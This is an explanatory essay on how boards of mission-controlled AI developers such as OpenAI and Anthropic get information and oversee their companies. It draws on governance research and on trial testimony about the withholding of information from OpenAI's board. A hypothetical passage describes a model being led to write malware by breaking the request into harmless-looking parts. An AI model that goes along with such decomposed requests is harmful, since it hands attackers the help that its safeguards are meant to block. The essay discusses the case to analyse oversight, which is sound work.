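# Board oversight and independence in mission-controlled AI developers

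## What a board does when no owner stands behind it

A mission-controlled AI developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence under a charter that binds it to a public mission, and a nonprofit or trust chooses all or most of its board. The two main examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. At both companies, part-time directors oversee full-time managers who know the company's models far better than the directors do. This structure combines features of business corporations and charities, and most research on how well boards work is about those two older forms.

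A board of directors has final authority over a corporation. It selects the chief executive, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and approves the company's largest decisions. The executives, who are full-time, salaried managers led by the chief executive, hire the staff and run the company from day to day. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them, as Anthropic explains in an account of its own governance.

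Some directors are also executives of the company. The others come from outside, and usually have a main job elsewhere or are retired. An independent director is an outsider with no employment, financial or personal tie that could sway their judgement, though legal tests differ on which ties count.

### Hours and pay

Most directors spend three to six hours a week on a board. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that independent directors spend more than 300 hours a year, up from less than 250 a decade earlier, based on a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body. Spencer Stuart (2024), an executive-search firm, found a lower average of 242 hours for directors of public companies, and 148 for directors of private ones. Another Spencer Stuart survey, which is undated, puts the figure for public-company directors at 321 hours,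 but only 95 people answered that question, and they did so for their most complex board. A safer estimate is 240 to 300 hours a year for a listed company and about half that for a private one.

Charity board members appear to put in similar hours. Heidrick & Struggles' *Association and nonprofit boards*, which draws on more than 500 board members across North America, reports an average of 172 hours a year. The last official figure for England and Wales dates from 2017, when research for the Charity Commission, the regulator, found that trustees gave 4.88 hours a week, or roughly 250 hours a year. According to the Heritage Alliance's summary of that research, 80% of trustees had no staff or volunteers besides themselves, so many of those hours must have gone into running the charity rather than supervising others.

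A board of ten directors who each work 300 hours a year puts in 3,000 hours in total, about as much as one and a half full-time employees. That time has to cover finance, pay, legal trouble and strategy as well as whatever the company is building. Adding hours helps only up to a point, because Sikora notes that directors who give much more time start to raise doubts about their independence.

Pay differs far more than hours do. The average director of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, earned $336,352, 59% of it in stock awards, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025). In information technology the average was $364,598, with 67% in stock. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board of Director Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, which covers a wider range of companies, puts the median in most industries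 at around $250,000. The "vast majority" of charity trustees are unpaid volunteers, according to the Charity Commission's *Trusteeship* (2025), a survey of 2,194 trustees in England and Wales.

Companies pay directors in stock so that directors will want what shareholders want. In a mission-controlled developer, stock pay can give directors a reason to favor profit over the mission, because they gain when the company earns more, whether or not it keeps to that mission.

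### The four steps of a decision

The economic case for having a board starts from the separation of ownership and control, meaning that the people who own a large corporation do not run it. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) credits Berle and Means with first documenting this separation empirically, in 1932. According to the paper, the separation can lead managers to strike deals with the company for their own profit, make little effort, spend on perks, or pursue growth and diversification beyond what serves the owners.

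Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explained where a board fits into this problem. They divided every decision into four steps:

1. Initiation: someone draws up a proposal for using the organisation's resources.
2. Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: someone carries out the chosen ones.
4. Monitoring: someone measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

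Fama and Jensen call the first and third steps decision management, and the second and fourth decision control. Management belongs with the people who know the work in detail, because that knowledge is hard to pass on. But those people may bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions, which gives them reason to tilt the decisions in their own favour, so somebody else should approve their proposals and check the results. An owner who runs her own small firm can safely keep all four steps to herself, since she bears the losses from her own mistakes. In a large organisation, the top-level control steps go to a board, which can hire, fire and set the pay of the top managers. Fama and Jensen prefer a group to a single overseer because several people are harder to draw into collusion with management than one.

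When a developer has a new model ready, research and product managers initiate the launch by proposing a date, a set of customers and a price, and attaching the results of safety tests. Ratification is the decision to approve the proposal, reject it, or delay it until the company has fixed a particular fault. Few boards would want to rule on every release, and Fama and Jensen expect a board to delegate many control decisions while keeping the final say on major ones. The board might therefore approve a general launch policy, let a committee or senior officer apply it, and decide the hard cases itself. Engineers then implement the decision by switching on the safeguards and opening access. Monitoring means checking afterwards whether the model behaved with real users as it had in the tests and whether the managers kept to the conditions, and deciding whether anyone's bonus or job should depend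 on the findings.

In this example, the managers who want the launch also write the test report that the board uses to decide. Fama and Jensen recognized the general problem. They expect a working board to hear from each top manager about the others, and from lower-level managers about the top ones. They also expect that top managers, especially those with board seats, can be fired only with the board's consent, because otherwise nobody would risk telling the board anything unwelcome.

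Fama and Jensen observe that companies, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits all have boards or something close to one. They infer that organizational forms that last under competition must control the agency problem at a tolerable cost. This explains well why boards are so common, but it doesn't show that any given board does its job, and mission-controlled AI developers are too young for their survival to count as evidence.

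### What disappears with the owners

A nonprofit has no owners in the usual sense because the law bars it from distributing profits to the people who control it, such as its members, directors or officers. Henry Hansmann named this rule the nondistribution constraint in his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. A nonprofit may still earn a profit and pay reasonable salaries, but it must spend any surplus on its purposes. Hansmann thought the rule solved a problem of trust. A donor who pays for food aid in another country cannot easily find out whether the food arrived, and will give more readily to an organisation whose controllers cannot take unspent money as profit.

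*A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) disputes that explanation. It points out that students can now consult university rankings, and that most dental practices run for profit even though patients have difficulty judging the work. This dispute is about why nonprofits exist and succeed, and it does not affect the rule.

The nondistribution constraint removes the danger of owners taking donations for themselves. Fama and Jensen stress that managers can still take them, and that an organization without owners also lacks three outside checks on its managers.

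Dissatisfied shareholders can elect different directors, whereas the directors of a nonprofit often approve their own successors. If managers run a listed company badly, a rival can also buy the shares, or win over the shareholders' votes, and replace both the board and the managers. Fama and Jensen regard this threat as a last resort that makes it safe for company boards to include insiders and experts whom insiders picked. Nobody can take over a nonprofit by buying it. A listed company also has a share price, which a nonprofit lacks. Traders constantly revise the price as they judge how the managers' decisions will affect future earnings, so directors can learn of trouble from a falling price even when the managers don't tell them.

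Nonprofits partly make up for the lack of owners through their choice of board members. According to Fama and Jensen, they seat few if any employees as voting members and favour substantial donors who serve without pay, because a person who keeps giving her own money has a reason to watch how the organisation spends it. Trustees of private universities mostly lack expertise in teaching or research, so they also rely on reports from faculty bodies and reviews by scholars at other institutions. Deans and presidents generally serve fixed terms, which forces an evaluation at the end of each term.

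A mission-controlled developer falls between the two forms. Its investors have a claim on its profits, but a nonprofit or a trust fills most or all of the board seats, so an outsider who bought the investors' shares would not gain control of the board. Donor oversight is also weak in a company that raises most of its capital from people who expect a return. Investors value the company each time they put money in, but their valuation measures expected profit, so it could rise if the developer cut its safety testing and shipped sooner. The directors have to find out for themselves whether the company is failing at its mission, because no market price shows it.

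### Duties in law

When a board has no owner behind it, the law partly takes the owner's place. Directors and trustees owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the body they serve. The duty of care requires a director to gather and weigh the reasonably available information before deciding, with the attention a sensible person would give in the same position. A director who approves a model launch without opening the safety report may breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires a director to act for the organisation's good rather than for private advantage, so she may breach it if she approves the launch because she owns part of the company that will sell the model.

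Neither duty guarantees a good decision, and US courts seldom second-guess directors who informed themselves and acted honestly but turned out to be wrong. Enforcement also depends on someone having the right to sue. In a corporation, the stockholders have that right, as Anthropic notes. A charity has no stockholders, so in the United States enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. Hansmann addressed the consequences of this difference in a later article, *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, which argues for a stricter rule on self-dealing in nonprofits than in business corporations.

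Loyalty is also difficult for directors of a company with both investors and a mission, because serving one can conflict with serving the other. One legal answer is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The law allows directors of a PBC to hold back a profitable model because it looks dangerous.

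However, no one presses the directors to weigh the public interest. Anthropic acknowledges that the PBC form permits them to do so but does not make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive. It gives this as its reason for adding a trust. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its trust as necessary, but its point about the PBC follows from who holds the votes and the right to sue.

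### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, and in March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the post within days. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.

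In 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, its first investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. By 2023 the committee had become the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic then changed its charter to give the trust a special class of shares, with the power to elect a majority of the board within four years.

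### Four conditions for an effective board

A board can do a poor job of ratifying and monitoring without anyone noticing, especially when no shareholder is watching. Four conditions must hold for it to do both well. First, the board must learn of the matter, because directors cannot stop a launch that nobody mentioned to them. Second, it must understand the matter, which for a model launch means being able to tell a reassuring test result from a meaningless one. Third, its members must be free to judge, with no job, shareholding or friendship that one answer would put at risk. Fourth, the board must be able to act, which requires both legal power and a company that will comply when the board uses it.

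Oversight fails if any one of the four fails, and fixing one can weaken another. Executives with board seats bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they would be judging their own proposals. The nonprofits that Fama and Jensen describe keep insiders off the board so that trustees can judge freely, but those trustees then depend on other people's reports to know what is going on.

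## How information reaches part-time directors and where it is lost

A director who gives a company six hours a week seldom sees its engineers at work. Almost everything she knows about its models comes from papers and presentations that managers prepare. Before a fact reaches her, several people have to notice it, think it important and pass it on in a form she can understand.

### From a test result to the boardroom

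In a hypothetical case three weeks before a launch, a safety engineer tries to get a new model to write working malware. The model normally refuses, but when she breaks the request into harmless-looking parts, it complies in 12 of 400 attempts.

The engineer first has to decide whether she has found anything. She may blame a quirk of her test, or record the result in a log that only her team reads. If she reports it, her team lead picks which of the week's findings to send to the head of safety, and will probably hold back any he expects to fix before the launch.

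The head of safety then writes a summary for the executives, which reports the 12 successes in 400 attempts as a 97% refusal rate. The figure is correct, but a reader may not realise that an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, independently of the others, a hundred attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. After another round of editing, the board paper may mention only that the safeguards performed well and that the team is working on some remaining issues, even though nobody has written anything false.

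Somebody also has to put the launch on the agenda. The chair usually sets the agenda, but often from a draft by the chief executive's staff, who know what there is to discuss. They may leave the launch out because they consider it routine, or because the next meeting falls after the launch date. If the launch is on the agenda, the board has only a few hours to cover it along with finance, lawsuits and pay.

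An executive presents the item and takes questions, probably without the engineer in the room. A director who doesn't know that attackers split up their requests won't ask whether the team tested for it. If a director does ask, the executive may not know and may promise an answer for the next meeting, when customers will already be using the model.

Small losses at each step add up. If a finding must go through five people in turn, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the directors about one time in three.

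A warning can also stop near the start of the chain, because an email to a manager reaches a director only if someone forwards it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), employees worried in emails that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing.

### How much a board can take in

Directors can also miss things that managers do report. *Are Boards Designed to Fail?* (Boivie, Bednar and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on boards and treats each board as a group of people who have to obtain, process and share information with one another. It describes barriers at the level of the individual director, the board and the company. IEDP's summary, *Barriers to Corporate Governance*, counts ten, including the size of the board and the complexity of the company.

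A director with a full-time job elsewhere may not open the safety report until the night before the meeting. A two-hour meeting of a twelve-person board allows ten minutes per director, less the time taken by presentations. The company may also replace its models faster than directors can learn about them, so a director who understood the last set of tests has to start again.

Information can also be lost when directors do not share it with each other, since they often know different facts about the same problem. One may have heard that the team testing for malware has lost half its staff. Another may have noticed that the latest test report is much shorter than the previous one. If each thinks their detail is too minor to raise, the board will not connect the two.

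Ruth Aguilera, who co-wrote the review, blames board failure on the way boards are set up, whereas the common complaint is that directors are idle or too fond of the chief executive. In Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, she said she doesn't believe that boards are "naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent". If she is right, a company that replaced its directors with more diligent ones would gain little unless it also made the job smaller or gave them help.

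Boivie and colleagues set out reasons why monitoring may fail, but they do not count how many problems boards miss that they could have caught. Their review therefore can't support some of the claims made about it, such as the conclusion in Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016) that boards are "highly ineffective" at overseeing executives. Their case is strongest against the idea that boards can monitor the daily operations of large companies, which is how Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, describes the view they criticize. Understanding six model launches a year is a more manageable task for a board.

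### Why an executive may stay silent

So far, the managers in this account have not wanted to hide anything. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) considers a chief executive who thinks about the consequences of telling the board. Boards in the United States both advise and monitor the chief executive, and they use the same information for both. If he tells the directors more, they give him better advice but are also better placed to overrule him.

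In their model, the chief executive knows which set of projects is worth considering. The directors have time to investigate only one set, so they learn nothing useful unless they know which one to investigate. Sometimes they can find this out themselves, but otherwise they depend on him. He first decides whether to tell them. They then investigate and decide how hard to press for their own choice. If they succeed, they choose the project, and if not, he chooses and they advise him.

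The chief executive wants good advice because it improves the project. He dislikes losing control of the decision, partly because he prefers a somewhat different project from the one best for shareholders, and partly because he values being in charge. In the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005) suggest that a chief executive who loses control in public may also lose authority over his staff and become less valuable in the job market.

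With simpler symbols than theirs, he discloses when

A + p × m ≥ p × b

where A is the value to him of better advice, and p is how much disclosure raises the chance that the board overrules him. If the board does overrule him, he would rather it chose with good information than without, and m is the value of that difference. The last term, b, is what he loses by giving up control.

In the model, p equals the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the uncertainty that remains after the board has given its advice. More independent directors find it easier to oppose the chief executive, so p rises with independence. When b is larger than m, there can be a level of independence below which the chief executive tells the board what he knows and above which he tells it nothing.

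Suppose, for illustration, that the chief executive gains 2 from advice and loses 10 if the directors overrule him, after subtracting anything he gains from an informed decision. Suppose too that directors who hear nothing never overrule him. Disclosure then gives him a gain of 2 and an expected loss of 10 multiplied by the chance that they overrule him, so he discloses only if that chance is below 20%. The table shows some variations.

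| Situation (illustrative numbers) | Value to him of disclosing | Value to him of silence | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors overrule 10% of the plans they hear about | +1 | 0 | Disclose |
| Directors overrule 30% | −1 | 0 | Stay silent |
| Directors overrule 30%, but their advice is worth 4 | +1 | 0 | Disclose |
| Directors overrule 30%, but losing control costs only 5 | +0.5 | 0 | Disclose |
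| Directors overrule 30%, but find out anyway half the time | −1 | −1.5 | Disclose |

The lenient board in the top row stops one plan in ten. The stricter board in the second row would stop three in ten, but it stops none because it never hears about them. A company that replaced the lenient directors with strict ones and changed nothing else would therefore have less oversight.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may do best with a "friendly" board, one less independent than they would otherwise want, when the chief executive's information is valuable enough to justify weaker monitoring. In other cases, shareholders do better to give up on disclosure and keep a fully independent board that relies on what it can discover itself. This makes sense only if the directors have a reasonable chance of discovering something. Where management holds almost all the knowledge, as it may at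 a company building new kinds of AI model, their analysis supports getting the chief executive to share information.

For a mission-controlled developer, a friendly board is a risky way to do that. In the model, success means shareholder value. Directors with a safety mission might accept being unlikely to stop an ordinary product, but probably not being just as unlikely to stop a dangerous one. The other rows of the table list ways to keep the board strict.

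One way to encourage a chief executive to share information with the board is to appoint directors whose advice he wants. Another is to make an adverse decision less damaging to him. Adams and Ferreira cite a 2002 article in a directors' magazine in which Joseph Bower says that formally overruling a chief executive amounts to firing him. If a board delays launches often enough that everyone considers it routine, one more delay does less harm to the chief executive's standing.

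The bottom row instead lowers what the chief executive gains by staying silent. If the directors have other sources, such as auditors or staff who can contact them directly, he may lose control of the decision anyway and miss their advice. With these numbers, he discloses once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. If discovery also cost him a bonus worth 5, a chance of one in eight would be enough. But Adams and Ferreira mention in a footnote that directors who spend little time in the company may not know what information they need, so they have trouble proving that he withheld it, which makes a penalty hard to apply. Adams and Ferreira also expect that requiring chief executives to certify financial statements will narrow the gap in knowledge. A signed statement about safety tests might do something similar.

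Companies can also separate advice from monitoring. Many European countries use or allow two boards, with a management board that works alongside the chief executive and a supervisory board that monitors him. In the model, he speaks freely to his advisers as long as they don't repeat what they hear. The supervisors can be fully independent without making the advice worse, but if he values control highly, he tells them nothing and they can monitor only with what they learn elsewhere. Separation therefore helps most when the supervisors have their own sources of information.

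Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that their theoretical model's predictions about how much managers tell their boards would be difficult to test. The model also makes two simplifications that matter in practice. The chief executive can withhold information from the directors but can't give them false information, and he always finds their advice worth having unless his aims and the board's are too far apart for it to be informative. A chief executive who wants to launch quickly and a board that mainly wants to prevent harm could be that far apart, and he would then have little reason to consult the directors, however friendly they were.

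### Legal rights to rely on reports and to inspect records

Delaware's corporation law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, allows directors to depend on managers. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports or statements from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on outside experts if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A director who approved the launch in the invented case because the head of safety reported a 97% refusal rate would normally not be liable, even if the model later helped somebody write malware.

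In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had not studied the merger agreement. The court held that section 141(e) protects directors who rely on a report only if the report bears on the decision and deserves good-faith trust, and that they cannot rely on it blindly.

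Section 5231 of California's Corporations Code, which covers charitable nonprofits, is more explicit about the limits. A director may rely on officers and employees she believes to be reliable and competent, but she must make reasonable inquiry when the circumstances call for it. She loses the protection if she knows something that makes the reliance unwarranted. If the engineer had written to her explaining the trick, she could not have accepted the 97% figure without question.

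Directors can also inspect company records themselves. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives a director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that her purpose is improper. California's section 6334 gives directors of charitable nonprofits an "absolute right" to inspect and copy records of every kind at any reasonable time, and to inspect the corporation's physical property.

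These rights would let a director read the engineer's log, but she has to know that there is something to look for, and the rights cover only what people wrote down. They also apply only to the corporation on whose board she sits, which could lead to a dispute if a nonprofit parent wants documents that its operating subsidiary holds. Reliance requires no action from a director, but by demanding records she shows the chief executive that she doubts him. Under the disclosure model, he may then volunteer less because he thinks she is more likely to overrule him.

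### What OpenAI's directors say nobody told them

The fullest record of how information reached OpenAI's board comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor. In spring 2026, jurors in Oakland, California, heard live witnesses and recorded depositions about the years before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

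The board had six members at that point. Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Witnesses who described the board as uninformed were therefore mostly talking about the outside directors.

Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and would want to show they had grounds. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, have since founded AI companies. Sutskever also holds OpenAI shares, though, which he valued at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI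 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman was defending his job and his reputation. All of them testified under oath, and on several points witnesses with different interests gave matching accounts.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to live notes from the trial in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said this did not surprise her because she was used to the board not being very informed. She took the episode as a sign that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company. Zilis testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about a launch of that size "without any semblance of board communication". In a deposition quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026),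 McCauley confirmed that Altman's failure to inform the board before the release was one of the reasons for his dismissal.

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Altman responded to the directors' complaints about his candour by saying there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and that he was not trying to deceive them. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and executives who did not expect much from it could have left the launch off the board's agenda without meaning to conceal anything. They would still have failed to recognise what the directors needed to know, but that is different from the strategic silence that Adams and Ferreira describe.

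**Safety reviews of GPT-4.** OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body and not a board of directors, reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that Microsoft made a version of GPT-4 available in India through Bing before this body had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she was troubled by the precedent for handling more powerful models. McCauley testified that Altman had not told the directors about the Indian release, and that this too contributed to his dismissal.

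According to Heath, McCauley also complained about two of Altman's statements on the reviews. One was that the safety body had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and the other was that OpenAI's lawyers had told him a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review. She called the second a misrepresentation and said that the directors had seen screenshots about it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports similar evidence from Murati. She testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the review, and she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth.

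Altman denied in court that he had misled anyone at the company. But the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo is one of the better supported, because Murati backed it. She was an executive who had worked directly with him and, unlike McCauley, she did not have to justify a vote to dismiss him.

If the accounts are right, these complaints are more serious for a board than the lack of notice about ChatGPT. Directors who know they have heard nothing about a safety review can ask for one, but directors who are told that a review has taken place, or that lawyers have ruled it unnecessary, have little reason to ask, and the law generally lets them rely on what they were told. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board cannot accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500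 an hour and that his opinion assumed they would prove their version of events.

OpenAI ran a fund that invested in startups. Toner testified that the directors learned almost by accident that Altman owned it. Guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo about possible conflicts between the fund and OpenAI's investors, so he emailed the board and some executives to find out how the fund worked, and the replies revealed Altman's ownership. In the deposition that Heath quotes, Toner said she was concerned that Altman had not disclosed this while serving as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

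Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund, according to trial notes by Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He had been its general partner, the party that controls such a fund, only temporarily. He said he had taken the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving it to anyone else on the team would have had bad tax consequences. He also said he recused himself from transactions between OpenAI and companies in which he had an interest. If all of this is true, he did not profit from the fund, but the directors still needed to know about his role to judge whether he was independent.

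**Statements to individual directors.** McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. TechCrunch reports that he told this to another director after Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Toner described a related episode from April 2023, when Altman emailed the board to propose that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. She replied that D'Angelo's situation did not meet the definition of a conflict that the directors had agreed on. Brockman then gave another reason, that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside the company. Toner said that Altman promised to talk to D'Angelo about it, and that she later discovered he had never tried to solve the problem.

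False reports about a colleague's opinion can weaken a board even if they concern no technical fact. The outside directors had to share what they knew to judge the company, and each would be less willing to share it if she thought another wanted her removed. They could discover a false report only by comparing what each had heard. Khaleej Times reported that Murati described a similar pattern among the executives, testifying that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman denied having created a "toxic culture of lying" and told the court he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

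The directors did learn of some matters in advance, and the outside directors could sometimes stop a plan they heard about in time. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the directors in the summer of 2022, months before its release, and Toner recalled that D'Angelo became a more active director afterwards. Altman also told them he was considering a personal contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to return to the board. Toner testified that she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected and that he dropped the idea.

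Drawing on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI stated in 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between him and the board, not from concerns about product safety. McCauley's testimony suggests that these two reasons are hard to separate. TechCrunch reports that she testified the directors could not trust the information they received, which put their main means of overseeing the business in doubt. Directors who cannot test a model themselves have to judge its safety largely by whether they believe the people reporting on it.

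Much of what the outside directors learned about Altman came from people who worked for him. Toner testified that the process that led to his dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. According to Reuters, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a consistent pattern of lying, and had set it out in a 52-page document at the board's request. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, while serving on the board with Toner and McCauley. Fama and Jensen expected managers to inform the board about one another, but here that took a long time. The managers also did not fully agree with what the board did next. Murati told the court that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process and that she wanted Altman back, and Sutskever voted to reinstate him because he feared the company would collapse.

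## How much time and expertise directors need

Suppose the directors receive the full malware finding from the hypothetical launch, including the 12 successes in 400 attempts, the transcripts and a plan for a fix. They still have to work out what it means and how to respond, which takes many hours of reading and requires knowledge that few part-time directors have.

### Reading a safety report

A safety evaluation report describes what testers tried to make a model do, how often they succeeded and which safeguards the company proposes. To decide on a launch, a board needs technical knowledge, experience of managing risk and experience of running large organisations, and few people have all three.

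Technical knowledge lets a director judge whether the results support the conclusion. Suppose the company changes the model, repeats the 400 attempts and records no successes. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, the upper limit at 95% confidence (a rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of attempts). At that rate, an attacker who tries 300 times has roughly a 90% chance of getting through at least once. A technical director would also ask how hard the testers tried, and whether the model behaves differently under test than with real users.

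Whether 0.75% is low enough is a question of risk management rather than technical fact, and people learn risk management in fields such as aviation, insurance and drug trials. A director with that background would want to know how much damage a single success could do, whether the company set its limit before or after it saw the results, and who can withdraw the model if the estimate proves wrong. A board draws on this experience when it approves a general launch policy or attaches conditions to a release.

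The board also needs management experience to judge whether the company can carry out its plan. If the company promises in its report that a team will watch for abuse around the clock, a director who has managed thousands of people will ask how many of that team the company has hired and whether their boss's bonus depends on the launch date. The board needs the same experience to choose, pay and replace a chief executive, tasks for which knowing how to test a model is much less useful.

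A director who spends three minutes on each page of a 200-page launch report needs ten hours to read it. With another five hours for questions and discussion, six launches a year would take 90 hours, nearly a third of the 300 hours that a busy director of a listed company spends on all board work. A committee can do this work for the rest of the board, but the other directors then depend on its summary.

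### When outside directors help

It is hard to measure whether outsiders improve a board, because companies choose their own directors. A company in trouble may bring in outsiders to reassure investors, so a simple comparison would make the outsiders look like the cause of the trouble.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) uses a rule change to get around this problem. Around 2000, US regulators and stock exchanges began to require listed companies to fill their audit committees, which oversee the accounts, with independent directors. Some companies already met the requirement, and others had to add outsiders. The paper compares how the two groups changed between 2000 and 2005. Because the rules had prompted much of the difference between the groups, it was less likely to reflect the companies' own fortunes.

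They also used data on stock analysts to estimate how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company. They treated a company as easy to learn about if many analysts followed it and their earnings forecasts were similar and accurate. They measured performance by return on assets, stock returns and Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets.

On average, adding outside directors made no clear difference to company performance, because performance improved where information about the company was easy to get and worsened where it was hard to get. Companies had also tended to act as if they knew this, choosing fewer outsiders when information was hard to get.

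Later studies of the same reforms partly support the result. In *Does Increased Board Independence Reduce Earnings Management?*, Chen, Cheng and Wang (2015) found that companies required to add independent directors did not, on average, become less likely to manipulate their reported profits, but those with low information costs did. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) found that the gap in knowledge between insiders and outsiders changed at the companies the rules affected, and concluded that companies can adjust their openness to suit their boards. Companies therefore have some control over their information costs.

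That conclusion is more hopeful than Adams and Ferreira's disclosure model, in which a chief executive may tell independent directors less. Both can be true if a company discloses more to outsiders while its chief executive remains guarded about the plans he most wants to protect.

### Is frontier AI the costly case?

An AI developer is probably harder for directors to understand than most other companies, in most respects. The people who know a new model best are the ones who trained it, and much of what they know has never been written down. An engineer may strongly suspect that a test is too easy but have no measurement to support this. The knowledge also goes out of date with each new model, so a director can't build it up over a decade as she might at a railway.

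AI developers publish long reports on their models, and government institutes and nonprofit groups test some of them. Thousands of outside researchers use the models every day. A director who wants to know what a released model can do may find more independent evidence than a director of a chemicals company could find about a new solvent. Outsiders know far less about models still in training, security inside the company, and the warnings staff gave before a launch, which are the matters on which a board can still change the outcome.

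Duchin and colleagues used analysts' earnings forecasts to measure how hard it is to get information about a company. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq, and analysts will follow it closely once they are listed. By the study's measure, information about the company will then become easier to get, even if its directors learn nothing more about whether its models are safe. The study also measured success in financial terms, so its results don't show whether outside directors make a company better at keeping to a mission.

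The study's finding supports making it easier for outside directors to become informed, either by giving them more access or by choosing people who can learn quickly because they already know the field. It does not justify filling a mission-controlled developer's board with insiders, who would be approving their own launches.

### What happened to experts on bank boards

Evidence from banks is a reason for caution about the second approach. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied US banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks where more of the independent directors had financial expertise took more risk before the crisis, by both balance-sheet and market measures. They did slightly better than other banks before the crisis and clearly worse during it.

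The authors think the experts supported the risks because, on what anyone knew at the time, the risks were good for shareholders. A bank runs largely on borrowed money and insured deposits, so its shareholders keep the profit when a gamble succeeds, while creditors and the public bear part of the loss when it fails badly. A director who understands finance and works for the shareholders therefore has good reason to favour more risk than the public would want. The authors also tested whether powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, and rejected that explanation.

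The investors in an AI developer are in a similar position, since they gain from a successful launch and other people may be harmed by a dangerous one. A technical expert who saw her job as serving investors could well make the board more willing to take risks, because she would understand the safeguards, trust them and reassure her colleagues.

The study found only an association, and banks already planning to take more risk may have recruited directors who understood it. By contrast, *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) examined the supervisory boards of the 29 largest German banks and found that banks whose board members had less financial experience tended to lose more in the crisis. Many of the least experienced boards belonged to state-owned banks, which also differed from private banks in other ways.

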